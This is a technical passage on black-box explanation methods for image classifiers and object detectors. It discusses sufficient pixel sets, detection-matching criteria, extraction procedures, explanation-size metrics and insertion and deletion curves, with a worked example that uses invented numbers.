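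Papers sometimes blur the distinction between smallest and minimal sufficient sets. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) informally describe an explanation as "a smallest part" of the image that is enough for the label, but their formal definition requires only that it be minimal.

Even minimality is hard to establish. One query shows whether a set is sufficient, but a set of 20 pixels has more than a million strict subsets, any of which might also be sufficient. Real explanations are far larger. Kelly and Chockler (2025) report in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* that the sufficient sets they extracted with ReX averaged 2,173 pixels.

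If revealing more pixels could never remove the original label, we could check whether a sufficient set contains a smaller one by removing each pixel on its own, without testing every subset. Any smaller sufficient set would stay sufficient as pixels were added back, so at least one single-pixel removal would also pass the test. Without that guarantee, a set can fail the test when any one pixel is removed but pass when fifty are removed together.

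Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete. If a set is not an explanation, this is easy to show by producing a smaller set that also works, but no efficient general method is known for confirming that a set is an explanation. In their proof, they take a logical formula and build an artificial model with one input for each variable. The full set of inputs is a minimal explanation of that model's output exactly when no assignment of values makes the formula true. An efficient test for explanations would therefore also give an efficient way to decide whether a formula can be made true, which is a famously hard problem. The result concerns the worst case over all possible models, so it does not show that any particular photograph is difficult.

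Practical tools do not guarantee a minimal sufficient set of pixels. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) describes the output of ReX as approximately minimal and not necessarily the smallest, but guaranteed to be sufficient for the masking value used. The guarantee holds because ReX checks the final set on the model.

### What counts as the same detection

For a classifier, "the same output" means the same top class. For a detector, the test can also cover the box and the confidence. Let the original detection have label l, box B and confidence c. A set S is then sufficient if the detector, given x_S, returns at least one detection (l′, B′, c′) with:

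l′ = l

IoU(B, B′) ≥ τ

c′ ≥ δ × c

The researcher chooses τ and δ. Setting both to 0 leaves only the label condition. A single returned detection must meet all three conditions. Otherwise, a low-confidence box in the right place and a high-confidence box elsewhere could together satisfy them.

YO-ReX tests only the label, and Kelly and colleagues state that the confidence may differ from the original. They also claim that extraction always succeeds, because in the worst case it reveals the whole box, whose contents are enough to give the right class. That is plausible for most objects, but the original detection came from the complete image. A detector that relied on a tap outside the box to recognise a sink could fail to detect the sink once everything outside the box was hidden.

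A label-only test can also confuse one object with another. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which presents a sufficiency tool for classifiers, shows this with photographs of several objects of one kind, such as a basket of strawberries. One strawberry is enough for the label, so the tool's mask covers only one or a few. This is correct for a classifier, but if a detector has found six strawberries, the same test would let the pixels of one count as an explanation for the detection of another.

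YO-ReX reduces the risk by searching only inside the target's box, but boxes overlap in crowded scenes. In the photograph of bottles on shelves, Kelly and colleagues found that the explanation of one yellow bottle contained several bottles, not all of them yellow. They suggest that the detector relies partly on colour. Alternatively, the test may have accepted a "bottle" box around one of the neighbours. Checking the position of the returned box would help distinguish these possibilities.

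The usual way to check position is an IoU threshold. *VISLIX* (2025) describes the convention for grading detectors, in which a detection counts as correct if its IoU with the annotated box exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. For an explanation, the reference must instead be the box that the detector predicted on the complete image. If that box is too large, the explanation still has to account for it.

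The third choice is how much confidence the set must preserve. Kelly and Chockler introduced the factor δ for classifiers after finding that a sufficient set can leave the classifier with very low confidence. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A small set of pixels kept that label on top, but with a confidence of only 0.04. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) requires a set to keep at least 90% of the original score when the hidden regions are blurred, and to have no strict subset that reaches this level.

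A confidence requirement cannot replace the label requirement. SAG, an earlier tool for finding several explanations of one classification, accepts any region that keeps the original class above a probability threshold, even if another class scores higher. With the threshold at 0.01, Chockler and colleagues found that the original class scored highest in only 2% of SAG's explanations on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

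Detectors discard candidates whose confidence is below a threshold. A "label-only" test therefore also tests confidence, and its result depends on a threshold that papers may not report.

Some definitions leave open whether the pixels must reproduce the box. Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024), in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, ask for pixels sufficient for the model "to correctly detect the object", but then describe the requirement as reproducing the original classification, which suggests that a box in a different position could pass. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) applies ReX's extraction to each detection but keeps the classifier definition, which doesn't mention a box. Unlike YO-ReX, it lets the set extend beyond the box and measures what fraction lies inside.

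### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector finds a dog with a confidence of 0.80 in an image divided into 100 equal patches. It reports an object only if its confidence is at least 0.5. Two explanation tools, A and B, each rank the patches. For each ranking, a researcher reveals the top 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 patches, masks the others, and records the confidence of the best-matching "dog" candidate and the IoU of its box with the original box.

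| Patches revealed | A: confidence | A: IoU | B: confidence | B: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last row is the same for both tools because it describes the complete image. If only the label has to match, A needs 5 patches, since a confidence of 0.60 is enough for the detector to report a dog. B needs 20 patches because its top 10 give a confidence of only 0.40, which is too low for the detector to report the box, even though the box is fairly well placed, with an IoU of 0.60.

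Adding conditions on the box and the confidence changes the comparison:

| Requirement | Patches for A | Patches for B |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 5 | 20 |
| Label, IoU at least 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Label, IoU at least 0.75 | 20 | 20 |
| Label, IoU at least 0.75, confidence at least 0.80 | 20 | 40 |

A's explanation is a quarter the size of B's, half the size or the same size, depending on the requirement, even though neither tool's ranking has changed. Tool A might rank the dog's head first, which would be enough for the label but would give a box around the head alone. A researcher who wants to know what makes the detector report "dog" would have good reason to prefer A, but A's five patches would be useless to someone investigating why the box ends at the dog's tail.

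Whether an IoU equal to the threshold counts can also change the result. B's IoU with 20 patches is exactly 0.75, so if the rule required an IoU above 0.75 instead of at least 0.75, B would need 40 patches while A would still need 20.

The counts are also approximate. The researcher tested only five sizes, so B could need anywhere from 11 to 20 patches when judged by label. The table doesn't show that any of these sets is minimal, and some of A's five patches may be unnecessary.

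### Extracting a set from a ranking

The procedure in the example is a coarse form of extraction. ReX uses a finer one called greedy addition. It starts with a completely masked image and reveals the pixels one at a time, from most to least important. It queries the model after each one and stops as soon as the model predicts the original class again. Greedy addition needs only a ranking of the pixels, so Chockler and colleagues could apply it to ReX's own maps and to heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE and other classifier tools.

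The time extraction takes depends on how soon the model predicts the class again. In the experiments, extraction raised ReX's average time per image from about 4 to about 6 seconds. Grad-CAM produces its map almost instantly, but extraction brought its total to about 4 seconds because its maps are noisier and take longer to process.

YO-ReX reveals all the pixels in the box with the same responsibility value together, which takes fewer queries but can include pixels that the detector does not need. Kelly and colleagues say the procedure continues until the detector returns the label, but their printed pseudocode has no instruction to stop then, so a literal reimplementation would reveal the whole box.

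Calderón-Peña and colleagues use binary search in IncX, their tool for explaining detections in video from vehicles. IncX computes a D-RISE map for the first frame, then shifts and rescales it to follow the object through later frames. To extract a set, it divides the map's range of values into equal levels. Choosing a level as the threshold reveals every pixel that scores above it. The search works as follows:

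1. Test the middle threshold.
2. If the detection returns, try a higher threshold, which reveals fewer pixels.
3. If it does not, try a lower one.
4. Repeat until no untested threshold remains between the last success and the last failure.

With 64 levels, this takes about six queries, whereas testing the levels in order could take 64. For later frames, IncX starts near the previous frame's threshold and searches fewer levels. Calderón-Peña and colleagues note that this saves time but may leave more redundant pixels in the explanation.

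The levels divide the map by score, not area, so moving down one level may reveal a few pixels or thousands. On a map with large flat regions, binary search can therefore overshoot the smallest sufficient threshold by a wide margin, even if it makes no mistakes.

Both procedures test only sets of top-ranked pixels. If a tool ranks a patch of grass first and the dog's head second, extraction includes the grass, even if the head alone would have been enough. A second pass that tries removing each revealed pixel would catch simple cases like this, though it wouldn't prove that the result is minimal.

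### Can more pixels undo a detection?

Binary search is safe only if a sufficient set stays sufficient as more of the image appears, because after a failure it never looks at smaller sets again. Calderón-Peña and colleagues assert that this condition holds, writing that "the property of being sufficient is monotonic".

Evidence from classifiers contradicts them. Kelly and Chockler, who also co-developed IncX, show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug", both when it sees the whole image and when it sees only a small set of the pixels. When they added a few more pixels to that set, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The paper's figure caption says they added 10 pixels and its main text says 20, but either number is a tiny fraction of the image.

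The ReX experiments also show that confidence can fall as more pixels are revealed. As Chockler and colleagues revealed the pixels of photos from the VOC collection in ReX's order, ResNet50's confidence averaged 1.22 times its confidence in the complete image. The most useful pixels came early, and some later ones counted against the class. The ladybird example shows the stronger result that the label itself can disappear.

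The assumption can also fail for detectors in other ways. In the dog example, A's confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.80 when the last 60 patches appear. That drop is harmless, but a similar one near the detector's threshold would remove the dog from the output. Newly visible pixels can also strengthen a competing candidate, which may then displace the original box during non-maximum suppression. These possibilities don't show how often the assumption fails in practice, and the published counterexample comes from a classifier.

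Binary search still finds a sufficient set, but that set can be much larger than necessary. Suppose that a map has eight levels, each revealing more of the image than the last, and that the detection is present at level 2, absent at levels 3 to 5, and present again from level 6 onward. Greedy addition stops at level 2. Binary search tests level 4, fails, and then tests only larger sets. It succeeds at level 6, fails at level 5, and returns level 6, which is sufficient because the search tested it.

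IncX's output can therefore be trusted as a sufficient set, provided the software returns a threshold it has tested. The claim of monotonicity is still too strong. *MiSS* handles the same issue better by listing monotonic sufficiency as an assumption, which readers can question.

Greedy addition finds the smaller set in this example, but revealing slightly more of the image makes the detection disappear. Kelly and Chockler consider a stronger condition that would exclude such sets, requiring the detector to give its original output whichever additional pixels are visible. A real image has too many combinations of pixels to check them all. A precaution that requires less computation is to keep revealing pixels after the first success and report whether the detection later disappears.

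### Why one detection can have several explanations

Objects usually contain more evidence than a model needs to detect them. A bus has wheels at both ends, and a network trained on many partly hidden buses may learn to recognise one from either end. Chockler and colleagues extracted two separate explanations for the bus with a person standing in front of it. The rear tyre was sufficient by itself, while the front tyre was sufficient only with a very small piece of the rear one. A photograph of a starfish gave four independent explanations.

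In theory the number can be enormous. No minimal explanation can contain another, and a result in combinatorics called Sperner's theorem limits how many such sets can exist among n pixels:

number of explanations ≤ C(n, ⌊n/2⌋)

The right-hand side is the number of ways to choose half of the pixels, which is about 10^29 for the 100 patches in the dog example. Chockler and colleagues show that an artificial classifier can reach this limit. The classifier outputs "yes" if at least half of the pixels are green, so on a completely green image any half of the pixels is an explanation.

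The tool MultEX looks for explanations that differ substantially from one another. It uses ReX's map and reveals one circular area of the image at a time. If the class does not return, the circle first grows and then moves towards pixels with higher responsibility. Once the class returns, MultEX trims the circle by greedy addition inside it. It repeats this from many random starting points and keeps explanations that overlap by no more than a chosen amount.

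MultEX found at least two non-overlapping explanations for 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50 as the classifier. Requiring explanations to keep 90% of the original confidence reduced this to 48%. The number of explanations therefore depends on what counts as the same output. For detectors, a strict IoU requirement would probably reduce the number too, because a foot may be enough for the label "person" but is hardly enough to locate the top of the box.

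Extra explanations can reveal errors that a single one would miss. For a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket", MultEX found two sufficient sets that included part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. A third showed part of the player's shorts and scored higher, at 0.25. A user who saw only one of the first two would have had reason to think that the classifier was using the right part of the image.

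If a black-box tool marks the dog's head and a white-box tool marks its hindquarters, both sets of pixels may be sufficient for the detection, so the lack of overlap is not evidence that either tool has made a mistake.

### Sufficient and necessary pixels

A set of pixels is necessary if hiding it in an otherwise complete image makes the detection disappear. In Kelly and Chockler's formal condition, every switch starts at 1, and turning off the pixels in S must change O to 0. As before, no strict subset of S may have the same effect.

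A sufficient set of pixels need not be necessary when an image has several explanations. Hiding one sufficient part of the starfish leaves three others, so the label may well stay the same. Kelly and Chockler prove that for monotonic classifiers, where revealing more pixels never removes a label, a necessary set must include at least one pixel from every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact would still produce the label. Without monotonicity, a sufficient set and a necessary set may have no pixels in common.

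A complete set of pixels is both sufficient and necessary, and no strict subset of it is both. Masking such a set shows what the model outputs without that evidence. For the washbasin, the complete set had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the full image, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". For a photograph of a colobus monkey, the complete set included the muzzle, and masking the set changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. Those pixels distinguished the colobus from the guenon, but the rest of the image was still enough for the classifier to label it as a monkey.

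A strict IoU threshold makes it harder for a set of pixels to be sufficient for a detection, because the visible pixels must recover the box as well as the label. It also makes it easier for a set to be necessary, because hiding a dog's tail, for example, may shrink the box enough for the detection to count as lost.

Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe a necessity measure for detectors called D-Minimum Subset, the smallest number of pixels whose removal spoils the detection. Their account is ambiguous about what counts as spoiling it. It first says that the removal must both change the class and push the IoU below a threshold, but then lists the two effects as alternatives. If both are required, a dog that keeps its label but has a badly misplaced box still counts as detected. If either is enough, that detection counts as lost, and the subset will usually contain fewer pixels. The IoU also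 compares the predicted box with the annotated one, so a poorly placed detection could be below the threshold before any pixels are removed.

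## How is the size of an explanation measured, and is smaller better?

Once a researcher has extracted a sufficient set of pixels for each detection, the simplest way to compare tools is to count the pixels. Papers often treat a smaller set as a better explanation. But the comparison depends on what the researcher divides the count by, and a small set can still be a poor explanation.

### Share of the image and share of the box

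The usual measure divides the number of pixels in the explanation by the number in the image. Calderón-Peña and colleagues call this the Explanation Proportion (EP). For an explanation S in an image I:

EP = |S| / |I|

The printed formula doesn't quite give this. Its denominator is the sum of a true-or-false mask's values inside and outside the explanation. If the mask is 0 outside the explanation, as one would expect, every explanation has an EP of 1. The paper's text makes clear that the denominator should be the whole image.

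Dividing by the image size allows for models that resize their input differently. A set of 2,000 pixels is 4% of a 224 by 224 image but only 0.5% of a 640 by 640 one. EP takes no account of the object's size, however. The alternative is to divide by the area of the bounding box B:

box share = |S| / |B|

EP equals the box share multiplied by the fraction of the image that the box covers. Yamauchi and colleagues use that fraction to choose their patch size. The box share can exceed 100% because a sufficient set may include pixels outside the box.

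For a single detection, the denominator cannot change which tool has the smaller explanation, because it is the same for both tools. It can change the ranking once a researcher averages over several detections. Suppose that a 640 by 640 image contains a bus with a 400 by 320 box and a bird with a 40 by 40 box, and that two tools return sets of these sizes:

| Tool and object | Pixels | Share of image | Share of box |
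|---|---|---|---|
| A, bus | 12,800 | 3.13% | 10% |
| A, bird | 1,200 | 0.29% | 75% |
| A, mean | | 1.71% | 42.5% |
| B, bus | 19,200 | 4.69% | 15% |
| B, bird | 400 | 0.10% | 25% |
| B, mean | | 2.39% | 20% |

On average, tool A's explanations cover a smaller share of the image, but tool B's cover a smaller share of the box. The bus has the most effect on the average image share, since even an unnecessarily large explanation of the bird covers almost none of the image, while the bird has the most effect on the average box share, since a few hundred pixels make a large difference in a small box. Reporting results separately for small and large objects shows these effects, which a single average would hide.

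An average also doesn't show how much the size varies across images. Chockler and colleagues report a mean area of 4.3% and a standard deviation of 5.1% for ReX on the VOC photographs with the ResNet50 classifier. Since an area can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests many small sets and a few very large ones. The median and quartiles describe such results better than the mean.

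Two sets of the same size may contain different pixels. Calderón-Peña and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on driving videos from BDD100K and measured an average EP of 1.25% for D-RISE and 1.51% for IncX. The two tools' sets had an average Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) of only 0.44.

### Why size needs a test

The empty set is the smallest possible explanation, but it is sufficient only if the detector still detects the dog when the whole image is masked. Sizes can therefore be compared only between sets that pass the same sufficiency test.

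Failed extractions can also distort size comparisons. If a tool finds a sufficient set for only the 60 easiest of 100 detections, its average set size may look excellent because the 40 harder detections are left out. Researchers should report the failures and compare two tools' set sizes on the detections where both succeeded.

A saliency map gives every pixel a score, so it has no size until someone chooses a threshold or an extraction rule. Suppose four pixels score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 keeps three. Squaring the scores gives 1.0, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, and the same threshold now keeps two, although the ranking hasn't changed. Greedy addition avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, but the binary search in IncX uses score levels, so it remains sensitive to such rescaling.

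Some papers avoid the threshold by measuring how concentrated the map's scores are. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on classifiers, uses the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality:

G = 1 − 2 × sum over k of (φ_(k) / ‖φ‖₁) × (d − k + 0.5) / d

Here d is the number of pixels, φ_(k) is the k-th smallest absolute score and ‖φ‖₁ is the sum of all the absolute scores. The index is 0 if every pixel has the same score and 1 − 1/d, which is practically 1 for an image, if one pixel has the entire total. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) instead uses the entropy of the scores, which falls as they become more concentrated. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe a simpler measure for detectors, the maximum of the normalised map divided by its mean.

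None of these measures involves testing the model or depends on where the pixels are, so shuffling a map's values at random across the image would leave all three unchanged. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of classifiers for remote-sensing images, includes an example image labelled "forest". A map made by hiding parts of the image had a Gini index of 0.08. A map from layer-wise relevance propagation, a white-box method, scored 0.47 because it concentrated on one small area, but the study describes that map as misleading.

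Different concentration measures can also rank the same methods differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that the Gini index gave better scores to maps with a few extremely high values, even when the rest of the map was noisy. Entropy and image compressibility gave better scores to the paper's own method, whose maps have lower peaks and a less noisy background. According to the paper, a map concentrated on the object and one concentrated on a few noise pixels can have similar statistics.

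### Why prefer a small explanation?

Chockler and colleagues argue that size indicates how much extraneous information an explanation contains. If a detector can find a dog from 3% of the image, an explanation that covers 40% probably includes many pixels the detector does not need. An engineer who suspects that the detector relies on the leash will learn more from the smaller explanation, because the larger one may show the leash, the dog and most of the pavement.

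With greedy addition, the size of the set also reflects the quality of the ranking, because unneeded pixels near the top make the set larger. Compactness is presented as a merit of other tools as well. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024), the preprint that introduced VPS, claims better interpretability with fewer regions.

The size of an explanation is only a proxy for how many unnecessary pixels it contains. A minimal explanation is not always the smallest one in the image, so a larger explanation contains unnecessary pixels only if some can be removed and the rest are still sufficient.

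Another argument for small explanations is that they are easier for people to take in. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* justifies compactness by the limits of human cognition, and Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad associate a concentrated map with "cognitive relief". This argument is reasonable for a heatmap that would otherwise cover half the picture, but it fails when the explanation becomes too small for a person to recognise anything in it.

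### Small sets that people cannot read

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, showed how far this can go. They define overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. To look for it, they used sufficient input subsets, which they had proposed in 2019. Such a subset S is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the probability f_c of the predicted class c at or above a chosen threshold τ:

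f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

The original search starts with the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the probability least. The pixels masked last rank highest.

Carter and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They kept the top-ranked 5% of each image's pixels, about 51, and masked the rest. The classifier ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate on both the full images and the reduced ones. When the 5% was chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 10%, the chance level. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced images averaged 19.2% accuracy, while people are about 94% accurate on full CIFAR-10 images.

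The problem also appeared in larger photographs. On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the image to keep a confidence of at least 90%, and many of those pixels lay outside the object. The pixels for a pizza followed the shape of the plate and included the table behind it, while those for a traffic light were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the 5% pixel subsets to test whether the original network's confidence was just an artifact of heavy masking. On the corresponding subsets of the test images, the new networks were about as accurate as networks trained and tested on full images. This suggests that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset. The evidence isn't conclusive, however, because a trained classifier chose the pixels using its predicted class, so their positions may reveal the class.

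A tiny, unreadable explanation may be faithful. If a model relies on patches of sky, the explanation should show those patches. Size alone cannot distinguish such an explanation from a small one that shows a recognisable part of the object.

Connected regions can have the same problem. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) searched for the smallest patch of an image that a classifier could still recognise. People usually could not recognise these patches. Reducing a patch slightly often caused a sharp drop in the model's recognition, so a set close to the minimum can also be fragile.

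Chockler and colleagues accept that smaller is not always better. They write that ReX's explanations are already so small that shrinking them further is not useful, and cite *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, by Kelly, Chanchal and Blake. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake note that many of ReX's explanations are so small that their value to a person is unclear, that some leave the classifier with very low confidence, and that very small ones may be a sign of overfitting. But they did not ask people to use the explanations or test whether smaller ones would be less useful, so their results support the concern without showing how small an explanation can be and still be useful.

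If Chockler and colleagues are right, differences in size should matter less as sets shrink. Reducing a set from 40% of the image to 5% leaves the reader much less to consider, but reducing it further to 3% may remove nothing important.

### The model also determines the size

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake ran ReX with the same settings on 15 classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The models with the smallest sufficient sets were from the ConvNext and EVA families, and their sets covered about 5% of the image on average. The average for Inception-ResNet V2 was about 25%. Since the tool was the same for every model, these differences came from the models.

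Smaller sets do not necessarily mean that a model has learned more relevant features. ReX's masked images look unlike anything in the training data, and a model that handles them poorly will need more of the original image left unmasked. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake suggest this as an explanation for Inception's large sets. Size therefore partly measures a model's tolerance of masking, and another masking value might change how the models rank.

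Explanation size also varies between detectors. With D-RISE on BDD100K, Calderón-Peña and colleagues measured an average EP of 1.3% for Faster R-CNN, 3.9% for the transformer-based RT-DETR and 8.2% for YOLO. These differences are much larger than the difference between D-RISE and IncX on any one detector. They may arise partly because the detectors find different objects in the same frames. Explanation sizes should not be compared between a black-box tool tested on Faster R-CNN and a white-box tool tested on YOLO.

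Studies conflict on whether the size of an explanation indicates that the model is right. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found that misclassified images had larger pixel sets, by about 2.6% of the image area, after allowing for differences between models. Carter and colleagues found that correctly classified CIFAR-10 images had the larger sets at every confidence threshold. The two studies used different images, models, search methods and definitions of success. ReX only has to recover the top class, while a sufficient input subset must reach a fixed confidence.

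Carter and colleagues even treat larger sets as a good sign in a model. When they combined several networks into an ensemble, both accuracy and set size increased, which they interpret as less overinterpretation. Small size can still be used to judge a tool, because researchers comparing tools keep the model fixed and check which tool finds the smaller set. Carter and colleagues were instead comparing models, using the same search method on each to see how much evidence it required.

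### Tools that search for small sets

A size comparison favours tools designed to find small sets of pixels. In Chockler and colleagues' experiments, ReX at each step refined only the smallest combination of image parts that kept the label. Grad-CAM does not test how few pixels are enough to keep the label. If ReX produces smaller sets, this shows that it does what it was designed to do, but not that Grad-CAM's map misrepresents what the model used.

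A control with randomly placed regions can help show how much of an explanation's small size is due to the search rather than the saliency map. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses saliency maps to find image regions whose removal switches off a particular visual concept in a classifier, and repeats the search with randomly placed regions of about the same area. For the vision transformer ViT, the median region size was 24.0% of the image with the maps and 27.9% without them. For ResNet, the figures were 46.3% and 60.7%. Most of the reduction from the full image came from the search, and the saliency maps added a modest improvement for ViT and a larger one for ResNet.

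### What does a compactness score add?

Plain area gives every pixel in an explanation the same weight. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, proposed the Compact Activation Score to include the strength of the evidence as well. They designed it for classifiers that distinguish similar classes, such as species of birds:

ξ = C × P_T / P_A

The score is C × P_T / P_A, where P_T is the number of positions in the complete feature map, P_A is the number with non-zero values in the explanation, and C is the explanation's total activation divided by a normalised total for the whole map. An explanation with half of the activation in a tenth of the positions scores 0.5 × 10 = 5. Higher scores are better, and an explanation scores higher when it concentrates more activation in a smaller area.

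This score can distinguish a small region with strong activation from an equally small region with hardly any. But it does not establish sufficiency, because C is calculated from the activations, not by running the model on the selected region alone. The score can also favour very small regions. A region with a tenth of the activation in a hundredth of the positions scores 10, twice as much as the region with half the activation. Because P_A counts every non-zero value, setting a map's faintest values to zero can also raise its score sharply while barely changing its appearance.

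Zhang and colleagues' method scored highest in all four of their main comparisons, for example 9.53 against 7.85 for the runner-up on bird photographs with ResNet-50. Their scoring formula uses the type of map that this method produces, so the result is weak evidence that the method would also score highest on a measure designed by someone else.

A similar ratio for detectors could multiply the IoU by the share of confidence kept, then divide by the share of the image the explanation covers. In the earlier dog example, tool A would score 4.95 with 10 patches and 4.0 with 20. The 10-patch set would rank higher, although its box has an IoU of only 0.55 with the original.

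### Reporting size with confidence and IoU

It is more informative to keep the numbers separate. Suppose that the box in the dog example covers 25 of the image's 100 patches. "Strict" here means the right label, an IoU of at least 0.75 and the full original confidence of 0.80:

| Tool and requirement | Share of image | Share of box | Confidence | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, label only | 5% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
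| B, label only | 20% | 80% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| A, strict | 20% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B, strict | 40% | 160% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A's label-only explanation is a quarter the size of B's, but the other columns show that it gives a poorly placed box and a less confident detection, so size alone is not enough to compare them. B's strict set is larger than the dog's box, so at least 15 of its 40 patches must lie outside the box. These patches may contain useful context, or B may have ranked background too high.

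Researchers can also compare tools at a fixed explanation size. Gu and colleagues record the highest confidence among boxes whose IoU with the target exceeds 0.5. If the dog example contains no better-placed boxes than those listed, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.40 at 10 patches. At 20 patches, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.76.

Plotting explanation size against a threshold avoids having to choose a single requirement. Carter and colleagues plotted the average size of their subsets against the confidence threshold, and one can do the same with IoU. For the dog, with a confidence of at least 0.5 throughout, A needs fewer patches than B at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Both need 20 patches at 0.75 and 40 at 0.9. At 0.95, B still needs 40, while A needs more than 40, and the next size tested for A is the complete image.

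## What do insertion and deletion curves measure?

The size of a sufficient set depends on the thresholds the researcher sets for IoU and confidence. Insertion and deletion curves avoid this choice by recording the model's score at every stage as pixels are added or removed. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined both curves for image classifiers in *RISE* because they wanted a test that did not depend on human annotation. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, a comparison with the annotated box would penalise a map for correctly highlighting the road.

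### Computing the curves

An insertion curve starts from a fully masked image. The researcher reveals the pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the explanation, runs the model after each step, and plots its score against the share of the image revealed. A deletion curve starts from the complete image and hides the pixels in the same order. If the ranking is good, the insertion curve should rise early and the deletion curve should fall early. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko therefore look for a high area under the curve (AUC) for insertion and a low one for deletion.

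Suppose the researcher runs the model at shares x_0 = 0, x_1, …, x_m = 1 and records the scores f_0, f_1, …, f_m. The trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, gives:

AUC = sum over k from 1 to m of (x_k − x_(k−1)) × (f_(k−1) + f_k) / 2

Other papers calculate the area slightly differently. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods, uses the plain average of the scores after each step, which is nearly the same if the steps are small and equal. Gu and colleagues reveal regions of different sizes, so they multiply the score after revealing each region by that region's share of the image.

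A curve cannot show what happens within a single step. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) hides 10% of the image at a time, a common choice for classifiers, so its curves cannot distinguish a map whose top 3% of pixels are decisive from one that needs the top 8%. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that researchers usually continue to the last pixel, but that some studies stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

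Nguyen and colleagues also list the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in score as the important regions are removed. When both metrics use the same steps, AOPC equals the original score minus the average deletion score, so reporting a high AOPC alongside a low deletion AUC repeats the same result.

### Insertion as graded sufficiency

Insertion curves are easiest to relate to sufficient sets when the score is 1 if the masked image passes a sufficiency test and 0 if it fails. If the image first passes when a share s of it has been inserted, and keeps passing as more is added, the insertion AUC is 1 − s. In the dog example, tool A passes the label test with 5 of the 100 patches and tool B with 20, so they would score 0.95 and 0.80.

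A real curve uses the confidence itself, which amounts to averaging over all possible confidence thresholds. Let s(δ) be the share of the image needed to reach a fraction δ of the original confidence. If the curve starts at 0, never falls, and ends at the original confidence, then, after division by that confidence:

insertion AUC = 1 − average of s(δ) for δ between 0 and 1

An insertion AUC of 0.90 means that a sufficient set covers 10% of the image on average, with all required confidence levels from zero to full weighted equally.

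Very different curves can have the same average. Suppose one curve jumps immediately to half the original confidence, then to full confidence when 20% of the image is visible, while another stays at 0 until 10% is visible and then jumps to full confidence. Both have an AUC of 0.90. A researcher who needs 90% of the original confidence should prefer the second ranking, and one who needs only 40% should prefer the first.

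The equation fails if the curve falls at any point, and in that case the curve gives information that extraction misses. If the detection returns early and then disappears until half of the image is visible, a set extracted by greedy addition still looks excellent, but the insertion AUC is low.

The shape of the curve also depends on the detector. For one image, Gu and colleagues plot a curve for Grounding DINO that rises steeply and then levels off, and one for Florence-2 that rises faster and faster towards the end. A late rise may mean that the detector needs many regions together, in which case no ranking of the regions could have made the curve rise early. AUCs from different detectors are therefore a poor basis for comparing explanation tools.

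### Adapting the score to detectors

A classifier's confidence in "dog" says nothing about location. Calderón-Peña and colleagues made two changes when they evaluated IncX, their tool for video. They multiply the detector's confidence by the IoU between the new box and the original box, and they divide by the original confidence:

g(S) = c_S × IoU(B, B_S) / c

Here B and c are the box and confidence for the full image, and B_S and c_S are those when only the pixels in S are visible. If the detector returns no match, g is 0.

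The formula needs a rule for choosing B_S when there are several boxes. Suppose a masked image gives one "dog" box with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.3, and another with a confidence of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.8. Choosing the box with the higher confidence gives a product of 0.27, while choosing the box with the higher product gives 0.40. Either rule is defensible, but a comparison must use the same one for every tool.

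The similarity score that Petsiuk and colleagues designed for D-RISE could replace the product of confidence and IoU, but it measures something different. Its cosine similarity stays at 1 if every class probability halves, so the curve would not show this loss of confidence for a detector without an objectness score.

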